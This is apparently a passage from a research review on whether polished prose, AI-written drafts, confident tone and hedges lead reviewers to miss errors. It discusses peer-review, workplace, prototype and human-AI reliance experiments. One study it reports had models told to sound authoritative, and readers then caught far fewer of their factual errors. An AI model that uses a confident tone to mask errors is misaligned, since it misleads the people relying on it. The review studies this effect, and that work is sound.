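Feld, Lines and Ross (2023), in *Writing Matters*, found a clearer effect with whole papers. Professional editors spent about six hours on each of 30 papers by economics PhD students in New Zealand. Thirty economists then each judged five original and five edited papers, without knowing that any had been edited. They rated the edited versions 0.2 standard deviations higher (0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10), and editing raised a paper's chance of acceptance for a conference by 8.4 percentage points. The gains were largest for the papers that were originally the worst written.

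However, the editors changed more than surface polish. They rearranged introductions, and their guideline required each abstract to state the research question, the method and the main findings. Adding a missing finding fills a gap in substance. The guideline also required them to cut needless hedges such as "fairly", which makes a paper sound more assertive. The students checked that the edited versions kept the original meaning, but the experiment can't separate the effects of better grammar from those of better structure.

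The economists also read quickly, spending a median of four and a half minutes per paper. That is enough time to form an impression but not to check an analysis. Feld's team say the experiment is most informative about quick decisions, such as choosing papers for a conference. When deciding that quickly, reviewers may have little to judge a paper by except how clearly the authors explain their work.

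Feld's team describe an older experiment with the opposite result, in which Armstrong (1980) rewrote the conclusions of four management papers and experts rated the better-written versions lower. Feld's team think their own study is more trustworthy because it used more papers and professional editors. Academics in 1980 may also have taken difficult prose as a sign of serious work.

### How many errors referees find at all

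Studies with planted errors count what referees find, but they haven't varied the language.

The best known is the trial with 607 reviewers described earlier, in which the reviewers found about 29% of the major errors (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008, *What errors do peer reviewers detect?*). Reviewers most often caught a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper reported this flaw, compared with under 40% of the other reviewers.

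A reviewer's verdict is related to the errors they find, but we can't tell which comes first. Some reviewers presumably rejected the paper because they found the flaw. Others may have disliked the paper early on and then looked harder for reasons to reject it. Clumsy prose would lead reviewers to find more errors only in the second case, by lowering their opinion of the paper.

The trial used published reports, so the prose was presumably polished. That may have contributed to the missed errors, but lack of time or statistical training could explain them just as well, and the trial did not include an unpolished version for comparison.

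### When AI writes the prose

Before AI writing tools, referees had some reason to rely on a paper's prose, because careful writers may also be careful researchers. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, tested whether this still holds, using papers posted online before peer review. Complex language used to go with better papers, but the relationship reversed among manuscripts written with AI help, so sophisticated prose is no longer a reliable sign of merit. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kusumegi's team also found that researchers who adopted AI posted 36% more papers than those who did not.

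Gartenberg and her co-authors ran an AI detector on the abstracts of 6,957 submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* from January 2021 to February 2026. The detector scores each text from 0 to 100%. In the two years after ChatGPT had become established, the journal received 42% more submissions than in the two years before.

The AI-heavy abstracts were harder to read as measured by Flesch Reading Ease, a formula that gives higher scores to short words and short sentences and doesn't count grammar mistakes. They used more jargon and more abstract nouns such as "operationalization", although they also had less passive voice and fewer hedges. AI text can therefore be free of grammar mistakes, sound confident and still be hard to read, which is a reason not to treat polish and ease of reading as the same thing.

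The table shows what editors did with papers submitted after ChatGPT's release. In a desk rejection, an editor rejects a paper without sending it to referees. Readability is measured in standard deviations.

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise | Average readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% | 0.04 |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% | −0.33 |
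| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% | −0.61 |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% | −1.27 |

AI-heavy papers did worse with editors. Poor readability explains only some of the rejections, because these papers still did worse when Gartenberg and colleagues held readability constant. The researchers think editors noticed weaknesses in the research itself and probably did not recognise the text as AI-written. They did not test this, and an editor who did recognise the style might have rejected the paper for that reason.

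In another analysis, they compared papers by the same author and found that AI use was no longer significantly linked to rejection, but poor readability was. This suggests that heavy AI use was partly a sign of authors whose papers would have struggled anyway. Clear prose still seems to go with better verdicts, either because editors reward it or because authors write more clearly when they have something to report.

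All of these findings are about verdicts, not the number of errors found. Using acceptance to measure quality is also somewhat circular, because acceptance depends on the same reviewers whose judgement is in question.

Reviewers have started to use AI as well, and by early 2026 more than 30% of the journal's reviews contained some AI writing. Gartenberg's team counted the words in each review related to topics such as theory and data, then compared reviews of the same paper, adjusting for each reviewer's usual habits. Reviews with heavy AI use focused more on theory, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and less on data, by slightly more than that. Many substantive errors are in the data and the design, so this shift could have a larger effect on missed errors than the polish of the submissions does. Word counts can't confirm this, because a reviewer may need only one sentence to point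 out a fatal flaw in a sample.

According to Stanford HAI's *How Language Bias Persists in Scientific Publishing Despite AI Tools*, a study of nearly 80,000 reviews from a computer science conference found evidence of bias against authors from countries where English is less widely spoken. Lepp, one of the researchers, argues that even after AI has polished the language, a reviewer's bias against people from a country can come out in other ways.

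### Grammar mistakes against factual errors

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) asked crowd workers, experts and AI models to compare AI-generated answers that contained deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

A judge who prefers the false answer may have missed the error, or may have noticed it and cared more about the grammar. Wu and Aji tried to correct this preference by asking judges to score accuracy and other qualities separately instead of giving one overall score. This made the AI judges noticeably better at assessing facts but did not significantly improve the crowd workers' assessments. Separate accuracy scores should have helped if the crowd workers had noticed the errors but given them little weight, so the lack of improvement suggests that many of them did not notice the errors.

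This result is from 2023, and current AI models seldom make grammar mistakes, so people comparing chatbot answers now rarely face this exact choice. Hosking's team found a similarly weak penalty for factual errors that arose naturally. Wu and Aji's crowd workers also had little reason to look anything up, unlike a referee or a manager who will be held responsible for a mistake.

### Do small mistakes hide the large ones?

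Typing mistakes, like clean prose, might make reviewers miss errors in content. Someone who reviews the rough ward report from the first section might correct "shoud", write out "wks" and add the capital letters, and may then feel that the job is done without having checked the 25%. Radiologists know a related problem as "satisfaction of search", in which finding one abnormality on a scan makes them more likely to miss another. If typing mistakes have this effect, cleaning up a draft before review should help reviewers find its substantive errors.

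Visible mistakes may draw a reader's attention. Three of Russell and Tao's raters said they found it hard not to correct mistakes in the typed essays, although their task was only to score them. Poor presentation can also lead a marker to stop reading early. Graham and colleagues cite Sheppard, who in 1929 described markers giving up partway and assigning a low grade, or taking one look and giving the grade the student seemed to deserve. In either case the marker has a poor opinion of the essay and finds few of its errors.

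But Russell and Tao's error counts don't show a clear trade-off between catching spelling mistakes and catching problems of meaning. Readers marked about three and a half more spelling mistakes per essay in the typed versions. If those mistakes had used up their attention, readers should have marked fewer problems of meaning. They marked slightly fewer awkward transitions, a difference that could easily be chance, but four times as many confusing passages. This isn't a fair test of the idea, because typing made every kind of problem easier to see and both versions contained the same number of mistakes.

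A fair test would keep the same substantive errors in every version of a text, vary only the number of spelling and grammar mistakes, and count both the errors reviewers catch and their false alarms. It should also record how long reviewers spend, since those with unlimited time can correct the spelling and still check the substance. Marshall's experiments varied the spelling and grammar mistakes but recorded only marks, while Schroter's counted planted errors but did not vary the language. Atlassian's experiment with a plain and a polished proposal comes closer to this design.

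## Do rough drafts make reviewers look harder than polished ones?

In 2026, the Teamwork Lab, a research group at the software company Atlassian, asked 950 full-time knowledge workers to review a colleague's proposal for reducing IT help desk requests. The lab discarded responses that looked suspicious, which left 903 reviewers. The proposal was to build a website where employees could solve computer problems themselves, and it contained two planted errors. It had no plan for getting employees to use the site, and it measured success by visits to the site rather than by the number of help requests.

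Each reviewer saw a rough draft, an AI-polished draft, or the polished draft marked "Status: Early Draft", chosen at random. The polishing corrected the grammar, added formatting and replaced plain words with business language. Reviewers then answered questions about the proposal and the colleague who had sent it. An AI model recorded which errors they mentioned in their written answers.

| Measure | Polished draft, compared with the rough one | Polished draft marked "Early Draft" |
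|---|---|---|
| Flagged the missing plan to attract users | 22% less likely | not reported |
| Flagged the wrong measure of success | 15% less likely | not reported |
| Time spent reviewing | 62% longer | not reported |
| Reading speed | 31% slower | not reported |
| Willingness to give feedback | 18% lower | same as the rough draft |
| Thought the author had put in high effort | 64% of reviewers, 1.7 times as likely | 69% |
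| Thought the draft was highly finalised | 37% of reviewers, 2.5 times as likely | 21% |

Reviewers of the polished draft thought more highly of its author's effort but reported fewer of its errors. The size of the effect on errors is unclear because Atlassian doesn't report how many people flagged each error in any version. If 80% caught the missing plan in the rough draft, a 22% reduction means 62% caught it in the polished one. If only 20% caught it in the rough draft, 16% caught it in the polished one, and most reviewers missed it in both.

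Atlassian doesn't give group sizes or margins of error either, but three equal groups would have had 301 people each. At that size, the 22% reduction would be statistically significant by the usual test only if at least a third of the rough draft's reviewers caught the error, and the 15% reduction only if more than half did. The evidence is therefore stronger for the first error than for the second. The lab calls the drop in error-finding significant without giving a test for either error, and its summary on Atlassian's *The Teamwork Lab* page mentions only the 22%, as if it applied to flaws in general.

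When the lab splits reviewers by age and rank, it reports steep drops in error-finding among people under 30 and entry-level staff, but no meaningful change among managers or people aged 46 and over. It concludes that experience protects reviewers. But if the three age groups were equal in size, only about 100 people in each saw each version. With so few people, a fall from 50% to 39%, the same 22% reduction, has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the lab could easily have missed a real effect on older reviewers. Managers also tend to be older, so the age and rank results may reflect the same finding.

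### Slower reading and fewer errors found

People spent more time on the polished draft and still reported fewer errors, which doesn't fit the idea that reviewers miss errors in polished drafts because they skim them.

If the time and speed figures describe the same reading, the polished text was about 12% longer than the rough one (1.62 × 0.69 = 1.12), and slower reading accounts for most of the extra time. But the lab timed writing as well as reading, so the 62% may include time spent typing answers. Atlassian also doesn't say whether it used means or medians, and a few reviewers who left the page open while away could have raised a mean considerably.

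Atlassian interprets the slower reading as a sign that the polished draft took more effort. This fits poorly with the idea that people check smooth text less because it feels easy to read, since the polished text seems to have been harder. The result resembles the finding at *Organization Science*, where AI-heavy abstracts had no obvious mistakes but scored worse for readability. Business language may have used up attention that reviewers would otherwise have spent on the plan.

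A formatted proposal may also look complete, so readers don't ask what is missing from it. Someone reading a few lines of rough notes may notice that nobody has explained how employees will hear about the website. That would fit the larger drop in detection for the missing plan than for the wrong measure of success, which was on the page. But two errors in one proposal are too few to show that polish hides omissions more than visible mistakes.

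The lab changed everything at once, so its results can't show which part of the polish made reviewers miss errors. If it was the business language, authors could ask an AI tool to correct the spelling and leave the wording alone. That would not help if reviewers were taking misspellings as a cue to read carefully, as the lab suspected before the experiment.

### Missing an error or keeping quiet about it

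The lab counted an error as found when a reviewer mentioned it. Reviewers of the polished draft were also 18% less willing to give feedback, which is close to the drops in error-finding. Perhaps they noticed the problems about as often but were less inclined to mention them.

In signal detection theory, this would be a stricter criterion for objecting, with no loss of sensitivity. The explanation is plausible because few people want to tell a colleague that a document that looks ready to send has no plan for attracting users, and it is easier to say so about rough notes.

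Tact is a less plausible explanation if the lab asked reviewers "What problems do you see in this proposal?" than if it let them leave the comment box empty. Atlassian doesn't publish the wording. A more direct test would ask all the reviewers afterwards whether the proposal said how employees would learn about the website. Those who had noticed the gap but kept quiet would answer correctly.

Whether reviewers hold back criticism or miss the problem, the proposal's writer doesn't hear about it. A reviewer who is holding back may only need an invitation to criticise, while one who hasn't seen the problem needs to read differently, perhaps with a list of things to look for.

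The lab didn't report how many false alarms reviewers raised, so they may also have made more mistaken criticisms of the rough draft, as proofreaders did with the typewritten pages in Black and Watts's experiment. Unlike those proofreaders, the reviewers also reported more of the planted errors.

The results are somewhat uncertain because an AI model coded the answers, and the lab doesn't report checking its coding against a human's. If the model missed a fifth of genuine mentions in every group, the percentage reductions would stay the same. But if it counted vague remarks such as "needs more detail" as finding the missing plan, that would make the groups look more alike.

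### Finality, effort and the "Early Draft" label

Reviewers seem to have concluded from the polish that the author had worked hard and that the draft was nearly finished. Either belief could discourage criticism. People may go easy on a colleague who has clearly made an effort, or trust that someone so diligent has checked the details. If they think a document is nearly finished, they may see no point in questioning its basic approach.

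The labelled version gives some evidence that reviewers held back because the draft looked finished. The share who thought it was highly finalised fell from 37% to 21%, and willingness to criticise returned to the level seen with the rough draft. Ratings of effort rose from 64% to 69%, though with groups of about 300 that difference could be chance. If admiration for the author's effort had been holding reviewers back, the label should not have made them more willing to criticise.

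However, the label came with an explicit request for feedback, which could by itself have made people more willing to criticise. Atlassian says the label almost entirely undid the effect of polish, but doesn't give the number of errors reviewers reported in the labelled draft, so we know only that people said they were more willing to criticise. The lab also didn't test a rough draft with the same label and request, so we can't tell whether the label and request together counteract polish or make reviewers more critical of any draft.

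By the lab's ratios, about 15% of reviewers thought the rough draft was highly finalised (37% divided by 2.5). The figure for the labelled draft was a little higher, at 21%, so the label seems to have only partly removed the impression that the draft was finished. The 15% is a rough estimate, because "2.5 times more likely" could also refer to odds, which would make it about 19%.

Reviewers may not always take polish as a sign of effort. They credited the author with work that an AI tool had done, and Atlassian doesn't say that it told them about the tool. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* describes another experiment from spring 2026, in which 961 American knowledge workers judged the same email summarising a business proposal. According to Atlassian, people judged colleagues who disclosed AI use to be ten times lazier than colleagues who did identical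 work, unless their company celebrated using AI. As readers come to assume that any tidy document has been through an AI tool, they will probably stop treating tidiness as evidence of effort, though they might still take it as a sign that the document is finished.

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, knowing the source didn't make people stricter with AI text. The researchers paid 297 people to edit three abstracts each for a made-up conference, with a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted a randomly chosen one of the three. The tendency to edit AI-written abstracts less than human-written ones, described earlier, disappeared when the researchers revealed the source, mainly because people made fewer changes to the human-written abstracts. They may have been reluctant to rewrite another person's work.

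This is only a loose comparison of rough and polished drafts, because the human-written abstracts came from papers already published at leading computer science conferences. Reviewers also accepted the edited abstracts about equally often whether people or AI had written the originals. The people who made fewer changes to AI text may have been right that it needed fewer.

### Checking in conversations with Claude

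Atlassian's reviewers judged a colleague's work, but many people now see polished drafts earlier, when an AI model writes one at their request. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examines this situation using real conversations. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, used its own models to analyze 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. The models recorded whether the user did any of eleven things that Anthropic considers signs of skilled use.

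In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or a small app. Users in these conversations were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points), specify a format (14.5) and give examples (13.4). But they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7) or ask Claude to explain its reasoning (3.1).

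These drops are larger in relative terms, because checking was uncommon to begin with. Users were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning in conversations where they refined its answers, and Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* puts the difference at 14.7 points. Together, these figures imply that users questioned the reasoning in about 18% of conversations where they refined answers and about 3% of those where they didn't, or about 16% overall. By the same calculation, users pointed out missing context in about 20% of conversations. So when Claude produced an artifact, users questioned its reasoning about a fifth less often and pointed out missing context about a quarter less often.

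Anthropic offers three explanations. One is that users treat the output as finished because it looks finished. Another is that people often ask for artifacts when looks or function matter more than factual precision, as when designing a web page instead of writing a legal analysis. The third is that users check the work where Anthropic can't see it, for example by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague.

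The third explanation is almost certainly true of code, since running a program is the obvious way to test it. Vonk (2026) objects in the blog post *Claude Academy is live* that it doesn't explain why fact-checking in particular drops when the output contains facts. But users can look facts up in a browser without telling Claude, and fact-checking didn't drop the most. Anthropic would need to compare documents with code to separate the explanations, because a drop for documents alone would be harder to attribute to users running the output.

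Users also refined artifacts more often, by 9.7 points, and people who refine answers generally check more. We would therefore expect slightly more checking in artifact conversations, so the drop is a little more striking than it looks from the raw figures. The difference in tasks could still account for all of it.

Even if the first explanation is right, it concerns something other than spelling and grammar, because Claude writes clean prose in ordinary chat too. The difference is that users can use an artifact or send it to somebody, which is closer to the sense of finality in Atlassian's experiment than to neatness. Anthropic counted checking, not errors, so nobody knows whether users who checked less ended up with more mistakes.

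Vonk reports that Anthropic later extended the index to over 50,000 conversations, including some from its coding tool, Claude Code. Users who had worked with Claude longer gave better instructions but didn't check its work more than newer users did. Atlassian's claim that experience protects reviewers doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because someone can have years of practice judging proposals and very little using Claude, or the reverse.

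### Sketches and finished-looking designs

Designers worried about finished-looking drafts long before AI could write them. *Effect of Fidelity in Diagram Presentation* (Yeung, Plimmer and colleagues, 2008) cites a 1992 account by a designer named Wong, who showed working prototypes to colleagues and clients. She wanted comments on the overall design, but people commented on colours and fonts, so she began turning her computer prototypes back into paper sketches. Lecture slides from the University of Washington also warn that a detailed mock-up looks "finished" and draws comments about colour, fonts and alignment.

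Wong's worry differs slightly from Atlassian's. In Wong's account, people made plenty of comments on a finished-looking design, but about the wrong things, so counting comments would not reveal the problem.

Schumann, Strothotte and colleagues (1996), in *Assessing the Effect of Non-Photorealistic Rendered Images in CAD*, asked architects and architecture students in Germany about three pictures generated from one computer model of a design: a precise line plot, a shaded image and an imitation pencil sketch. Of about 150 people who received the questionnaire, 54 returned it.

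Of the roughly 36 people who regularly used design software, 53% would show a client the sketch as a first draft, but only 8% would use it for a final presentation. To suggest changes, 69% said they would draw directly on the sketch, while 33% would draw on the shaded image. Their willingness to describe changes in words, point at the picture or draw on a separate sheet was about the same for each image.

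People's answers differed only on whether they would draw on the picture, so the sketch may have encouraged drawing more than criticism. People also saw all the pictures at once and said what they would do, and nobody counted the flaws they found. The survey is good evidence that architects see a sketch as unfinished and a shaded image as closer to final, but it provides little evidence about error-finding.

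Yeung and colleagues ran a much better test with a fixed-error design. They drew five web forms of the kind that asks for personal details, each with 58 elements, and planted 22 design errors in each. Software then tidied the drawings to different degrees by straightening lines, aligning boxes and replacing handwriting with printed type. Thirty students each reviewed five forms, one in each of these versions:

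- hand-drawn, on paper
- hand-drawn, on a tablet computer
- slightly tidied, on the tablet
- mostly tidied, on the tablet
- fully tidied, on the tablet

The students had up to twelve minutes per form to improve the design. The researchers varied the order, so that practice or tiredness would not favour one version.

The tidier the form looked, the fewer planted errors the students corrected. They corrected significantly fewer in the fully tidied form than in the slightly tidied form or either hand-drawn form. Yet 17 of the 30 students liked the fully tidied form best, and 20 liked the hand-drawn tablet version least. This is the clearest evidence from the experiments on rough and finished drafts that people can prefer the version in which they correct the fewest errors.

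The study has some weaknesses. The software made boxes of the same type similar in size, which may have hidden some of the planted errors, since the students' task included spotting boxes of the wrong size. Students also corrected the forms with a pen, so some may have noticed a fault in a neat form but not wanted to scribble on it. Atlassian's reviewers may likewise have noticed problems they didn't mention.

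The medium also mattered. Students corrected about 2.4 more planted errors in the hand-drawn form on paper than in the same kind of drawing on the tablet. They made about 3.6 more changes in all on paper, of which about 0.9 did not follow accepted design guidelines. The students had never used a tablet computer before, and its controls may have distracted them.

In an earlier experiment that Yeung and colleagues describe, Plimmer and Apperley had people revise form designs in either a sketching program or a standard design program. Participants made significantly more substantive changes to the sketches, but they thought they had changed the formal designs more because they had spent so long tidying them. If reviewers of polished text are similarly mistaken, asking them how thoroughly they checked it will be of little use.

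### Usability tests that found no difference

Other researchers have watched people use rough and finished prototypes, and have usually found the same number of problems in both. Virzi, Sokolov and Karis (1996), in *Usability Problem Identification Using Both Low- and High-Fidelity Prototypes*, gave twenty students three search tasks on an electronic encyclopedia. Half used the real device, while the other half pressed buttons on a paper drawing of it and an experimenter swapped index cards to show what would appear on the screen.

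The students found 38 different problems. Each student with the paper version ran into 34% of them on average, compared with 38% for the real device, a gap that could easily be chance. In a second experiment, students tried out a telephone service, which was either a working system or an experimenter reading out its messages. The rough version exposed slightly more of the problems, 46% against 40%. Both groups also tended to run into the same problems.

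With ten people in each group, these experiments could have missed a modest difference. But MeasuringU, a company that researches ease of use, lists three later comparisons of paper and computer prototypes, and none found a difference in the number of problems. In one of them, the paper tests took about 30% longer.

Experts may even be better at finding faults in a more finished version. Virzi and colleagues describe a study by Nielsen in which specialists who inspected a computer mock-up of an interface were more likely to find major problems than those who inspected a paper one. Virzi and colleagues doubt the result because Nielsen gave few details of the method and did not validate the ratings of which problems were major. The study is still relevant because inspecting a design is closer to reviewing a draft than using the design is.

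The conflict with Yeung's results probably comes from how the researchers counted problems. In Virzi's experiments, they counted a problem whenever a student got confused or pressed the wrong button, even if the student never realised that anything was wrong. Being polite about a finished product, or assuming that it was too late to change, would hardly affect that count. Yeung's students, like Plimmer and Apperley's participants, had to decide that something was wrong and then change it, and Atlassian's reviewers had to put their objections into words. A finished look seems to matter more when finding a problem depends on someone choosing to question the work.

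Reading a proposal is that kind of task. Someone testing the help-desk website would soon get stuck if a page didn't load, but a reader of the proposal can get to the end without noticing that it has no plan for attracting users.

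## Does a confident tone hide factual errors?

A reader of Atlassian's help-desk proposal could find the missing plan by asking what a launch needs and checking the text for it. A wrong fact is harder to spot from the text alone. Nothing in the sentence "The capital of Vanuatu is Luganville" shows that the capital is really Port Vila, so a reader has to know that already or look it up. A reader who does neither may judge the claim by how sure the writer sounds.

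Unlike Atlassian's experiment, a second experiment on AI-written text, by Hosking and colleagues, varied tone by itself. Five models wrote 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound cautious and uncertain in some of these, as if they didn't know the topic, and authoritative and persuasive in others. Of two more instructions, one asked for simple words and the other for long words and technical terms.

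Crowdworkers, who never saw the model's instructions, marked each text for seven kinds of error. They were asked to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers then checked 300 of the texts themselves to estimate how many really contained errors. They left out texts in which the model had refused the task, because the cautious instruction had raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%.

| Hidden instruction | Crowd marked a factual error | Researchers marked a factual error | Crowd's rate as a share of the researchers' |
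|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% of texts | 20.3% of texts | 21% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Use simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Use complex words | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

In texts written with no instruction about tone, the crowd marked errors at about a fifth of the researchers' rate. The figure was over half for cautious texts and under a tenth for assertive ones. The crowd also got the order of the tones backwards, marking the fewest errors in the assertive texts and the most in the cautious ones, which the researchers found the most accurate. Hosking and colleagues think the cautious texts had fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

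Complex language doesn't seem to hide factual errors the way a confident tone does. The crowd's rate was 20% of the researchers' for simple words and 24% for complex ones, both close to the figure with no instruction.

### What the crowd's figures leave open

The last column isn't a detection rate, because some of the crowd's marks may have fallen on texts that the researchers thought were correct. If half of the marks on cautious texts were false alarms, the crowd caught well under half of the errors there. Without a count of false alarms, we can't tell whether the assertive tone made people worse at telling true from false or only less inclined to object.

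The crowd seems to have been less inclined to object to assertive texts. The researchers found repetition in 10.5% of these texts, but the crowd marked it in only 1.2%. With no instruction, the figures were 5.1% and 3.2%. Readers can notice repetition without looking anything up, so a failure to check facts can't explain this gap, which looks more like a halo effect.

The researchers also took the most common of four crowdworkers' verdicts on each text, which hides errors that only one person spotted. If each crowdworker caught 30% of the errors independently, the combined verdict would catch only about 22%. Individual crowdworkers therefore probably caught somewhat more errors than the table shows, especially where the crowd's rate is lowest.

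The researchers' own error rates come from few texts, so the differences between them could be chance. The percentages match 12 errors in 59 texts with no instruction, 6 in 48 for the cautious tone and 14 in 57 for the assertive one. The main finding would hold even if the true error rate was the same for every tone, because the crowd marked errors in about three times as many cautious texts as assertive ones.

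A more serious problem is that the models wrote new texts for each instruction, so the assertive texts may have contained errors that were harder to spot, such as precise but invented details. The researchers also used their own marks as the expert standard, although they knew which texts they expected people to misjudge and could recognise an assertive text. They acknowledge that their marks are not strictly unbiased.

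The crowdworkers also had too little time to look up many facts. They earned £0.60 for checking two texts, and the median pay of over £13 an hour implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. The models date from 2023, and current ones make fewer simple mistakes, but a reader in a hurry still has little besides tone to go by.

### Adding doubt to the same answer

A hedge is a phrase that expresses doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but". Researchers can add one to an existing answer without changing its content, so the errors stay the same. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) did this in *I'm Not Sure, But*, where 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine. These were lightly edited replies from Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were wrong. Everyone could also search the web.

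One group saw plain answers. The other two saw hedges on half of the answers, with first-person wording for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal wording for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right.

Each question has two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong AI answer counts as catching the error, and rejecting a right one counts as a false alarm. The table gives the rates Kim and colleagues estimated, along with d′ (sensitivity) and c (lower when people object more readily), both calculated from those rates.

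| AI answers | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group that saw no hedges | 33.0% | 11.5% | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| First-person group, plain answers | 43.6% | 7.8% | 1.26 | 0.79 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 52.0% | 10.8% | 1.29 | 0.59 |
| Impersonal group, plain answers | 32.8% | 5.2% | 1.18 | 1.04 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 48.0% | 16.9% | 0.91 | 0.50 |

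Within each group, people rejected more wrong answers when they saw a hedge, but they also rejected more right ones. The first-person hedge left their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) almost unchanged, and the impersonal one lowered it, so hedges mostly made people more suspicious. We'd expect this from a hedge placed at random, unless it leads people to look up the answer. With first-person hedges, the share who said they had done their own web search rose from 23% to 34%.

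Extra suspicion was useful here because half of the AI's answers were wrong. The first-person hedge led people to reject 8.4 more of every hundred wrong answers, but also 3.0 more of every hundred right ones. At those rates, it increases the number of correct decisions only if more than about a quarter of the AI's answers are wrong. For the impersonal hedge, the threshold is about 43%.

Hedging looks better when whole groups are compared. People in the first-person group got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% in the group that saw no hedges, and they did better even on answers without a hedge. Perhaps occasional hedges lead people to check all of an AI's answers, but the split by right and wrong answers was exploratory, and the groups had only about 100 people each. The impersonal group got 67.9% right overall, which was not significantly higher than the group with no hedges.

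People who saw the AI's wrong answers did worse than people who had no AI, even when the answers were hedged. A fourth group, which had no AI, got 64.7% of the same four questions right, about twice the rate of people who saw the wrong answers without hedges.

Kim and colleagues also measured trust. People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often (74.8% vs. 80.9% of the time) and were less keen to use it again. These results alone don't show whether anyone caught an error.

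### Putting the doubt in the right place

Hedges should be more useful if they appear on wrong answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with recordings of a puzzle task. In the original task, a person who could not see the board told an AI which of 24 similar-looking pieces to place, and the AI replied that it had done so. In the new study, 210 people read these exchanges and decided whether to accept each move. The AI had chosen the right piece only 36% of the time.

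The moves stayed the same in every version, so this is a fixed-error design. The researchers varied only the AI's message or whether people could see the board. In the table, a rejection is any response other than accepting the move, such as undoing it or asking the AI to explain.

| What people saw | Wrong moves rejected | Right moves rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 22% | 21% | 0.02 |
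| Message plus an exact description of the piece | 43% | 21% | 0.61 |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 64% | 26% | 0.98 |
| Description, with hedges where the AI was unsure | 50% | 40% | 0.25 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 70% | 35% | 0.90 |

With the original message, people could not tell the AI's right moves from its wrong ones. They rated how confident the AI seemed at 86 out of 100 and accepted nearly four in five of its moves, whether right or wrong.

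The exact description doubled the share of wrong moves that people rejected and didn't increase false alarms, even though the AI sounded just as confident as before. It helped because people could compare it with the instruction. For example, if the instruction was to place the pink spiral and the message describes a blue one, people can see the error. A confident tone hides fewer errors when the text includes the details readers need to check it.

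Hedges on wrong moves helped further, with little loss of right moves. However, the researchers placed these hedges using their own knowledge of which moves were wrong, which no real AI tool has. For a realistic version, they added hedges to the moves the AI had reported being unsure about when they questioned it separately. Of these 42 moves, 29 (69%) were wrong, which is hardly better than chance because 64% of all the moves were wrong.

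People still took the AI's hedges seriously. They accepted right moves less often when a hedge appeared, with acceptance falling from 87% to 49%. They accepted unhedged wrong moves slightly more often than wrong moves shown when there were no hedges at all (62% against 56%), although that difference could be chance. Overall, people seemed to tell right moves from wrong ones less well with the AI's own hedges than with the description alone, but this difference wasn't statistically significant either.

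Poelitz and colleagues summarise the medical experiment as showing that hedges reduced reliance without improving accuracy. That fits Kim and colleagues' comparison within their first-person group, where people were right 75.7% of the time with hedged answers and 73.6% with plain ones, but not their results for the group as a whole. In both experiments, badly placed hedges mainly made people doubt more. The puzzle experiment also showed that well-placed hedges can make people better at finding errors, though its participants said what they would do next instead of working with a live AI.

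### Longer explanations and greater confidence

A long explanation can also make an answer sound authoritative. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 301 people estimate how likely AI answers to exam and trivia questions were to be correct. The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones using AUC, the chance that a person gives a higher estimate to a randomly picked right answer than to a randomly picked wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

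People who read the AI's ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, while the models' internal confidence, which people could not see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. So the explanations left out information the models had about which answers were likely to be wrong.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length and stated confidence of the explanations. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People trusted the long explanations most and the briefest responses least, but longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest responses.

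In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solving reasoning puzzles became more accurate when they saw an AI's prediction. Adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. People who saw AI-written explanations were the least likely to recover from a wrong prediction, and those who saw the AI's probabilities were the most likely, though these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

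These results seem to conflict with the puzzle experiment, where five extra words of description made people much better at spotting errors. The difference is probably that participants in the puzzle study could check the description against the instruction in front of them. Most people in Steyvers and colleagues' study didn't know enough about physics or law to find fault with a paragraph of reasoning, so more reasoning only made them more likely to believe it. Extra detail in a draft may help a reviewer if it includes figures or sources to check the claim against, but may do harm if it only elaborates on the claim.

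Steyvers and colleagues also looked at what would happen if an AI's tone matched its internal confidence. They reanalyzed their data, keeping only the cases where it did, such as when the AI said "I am not sure" about an answer with low internal confidence. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they were no more accurate when they had to answer the exam questions themselves.

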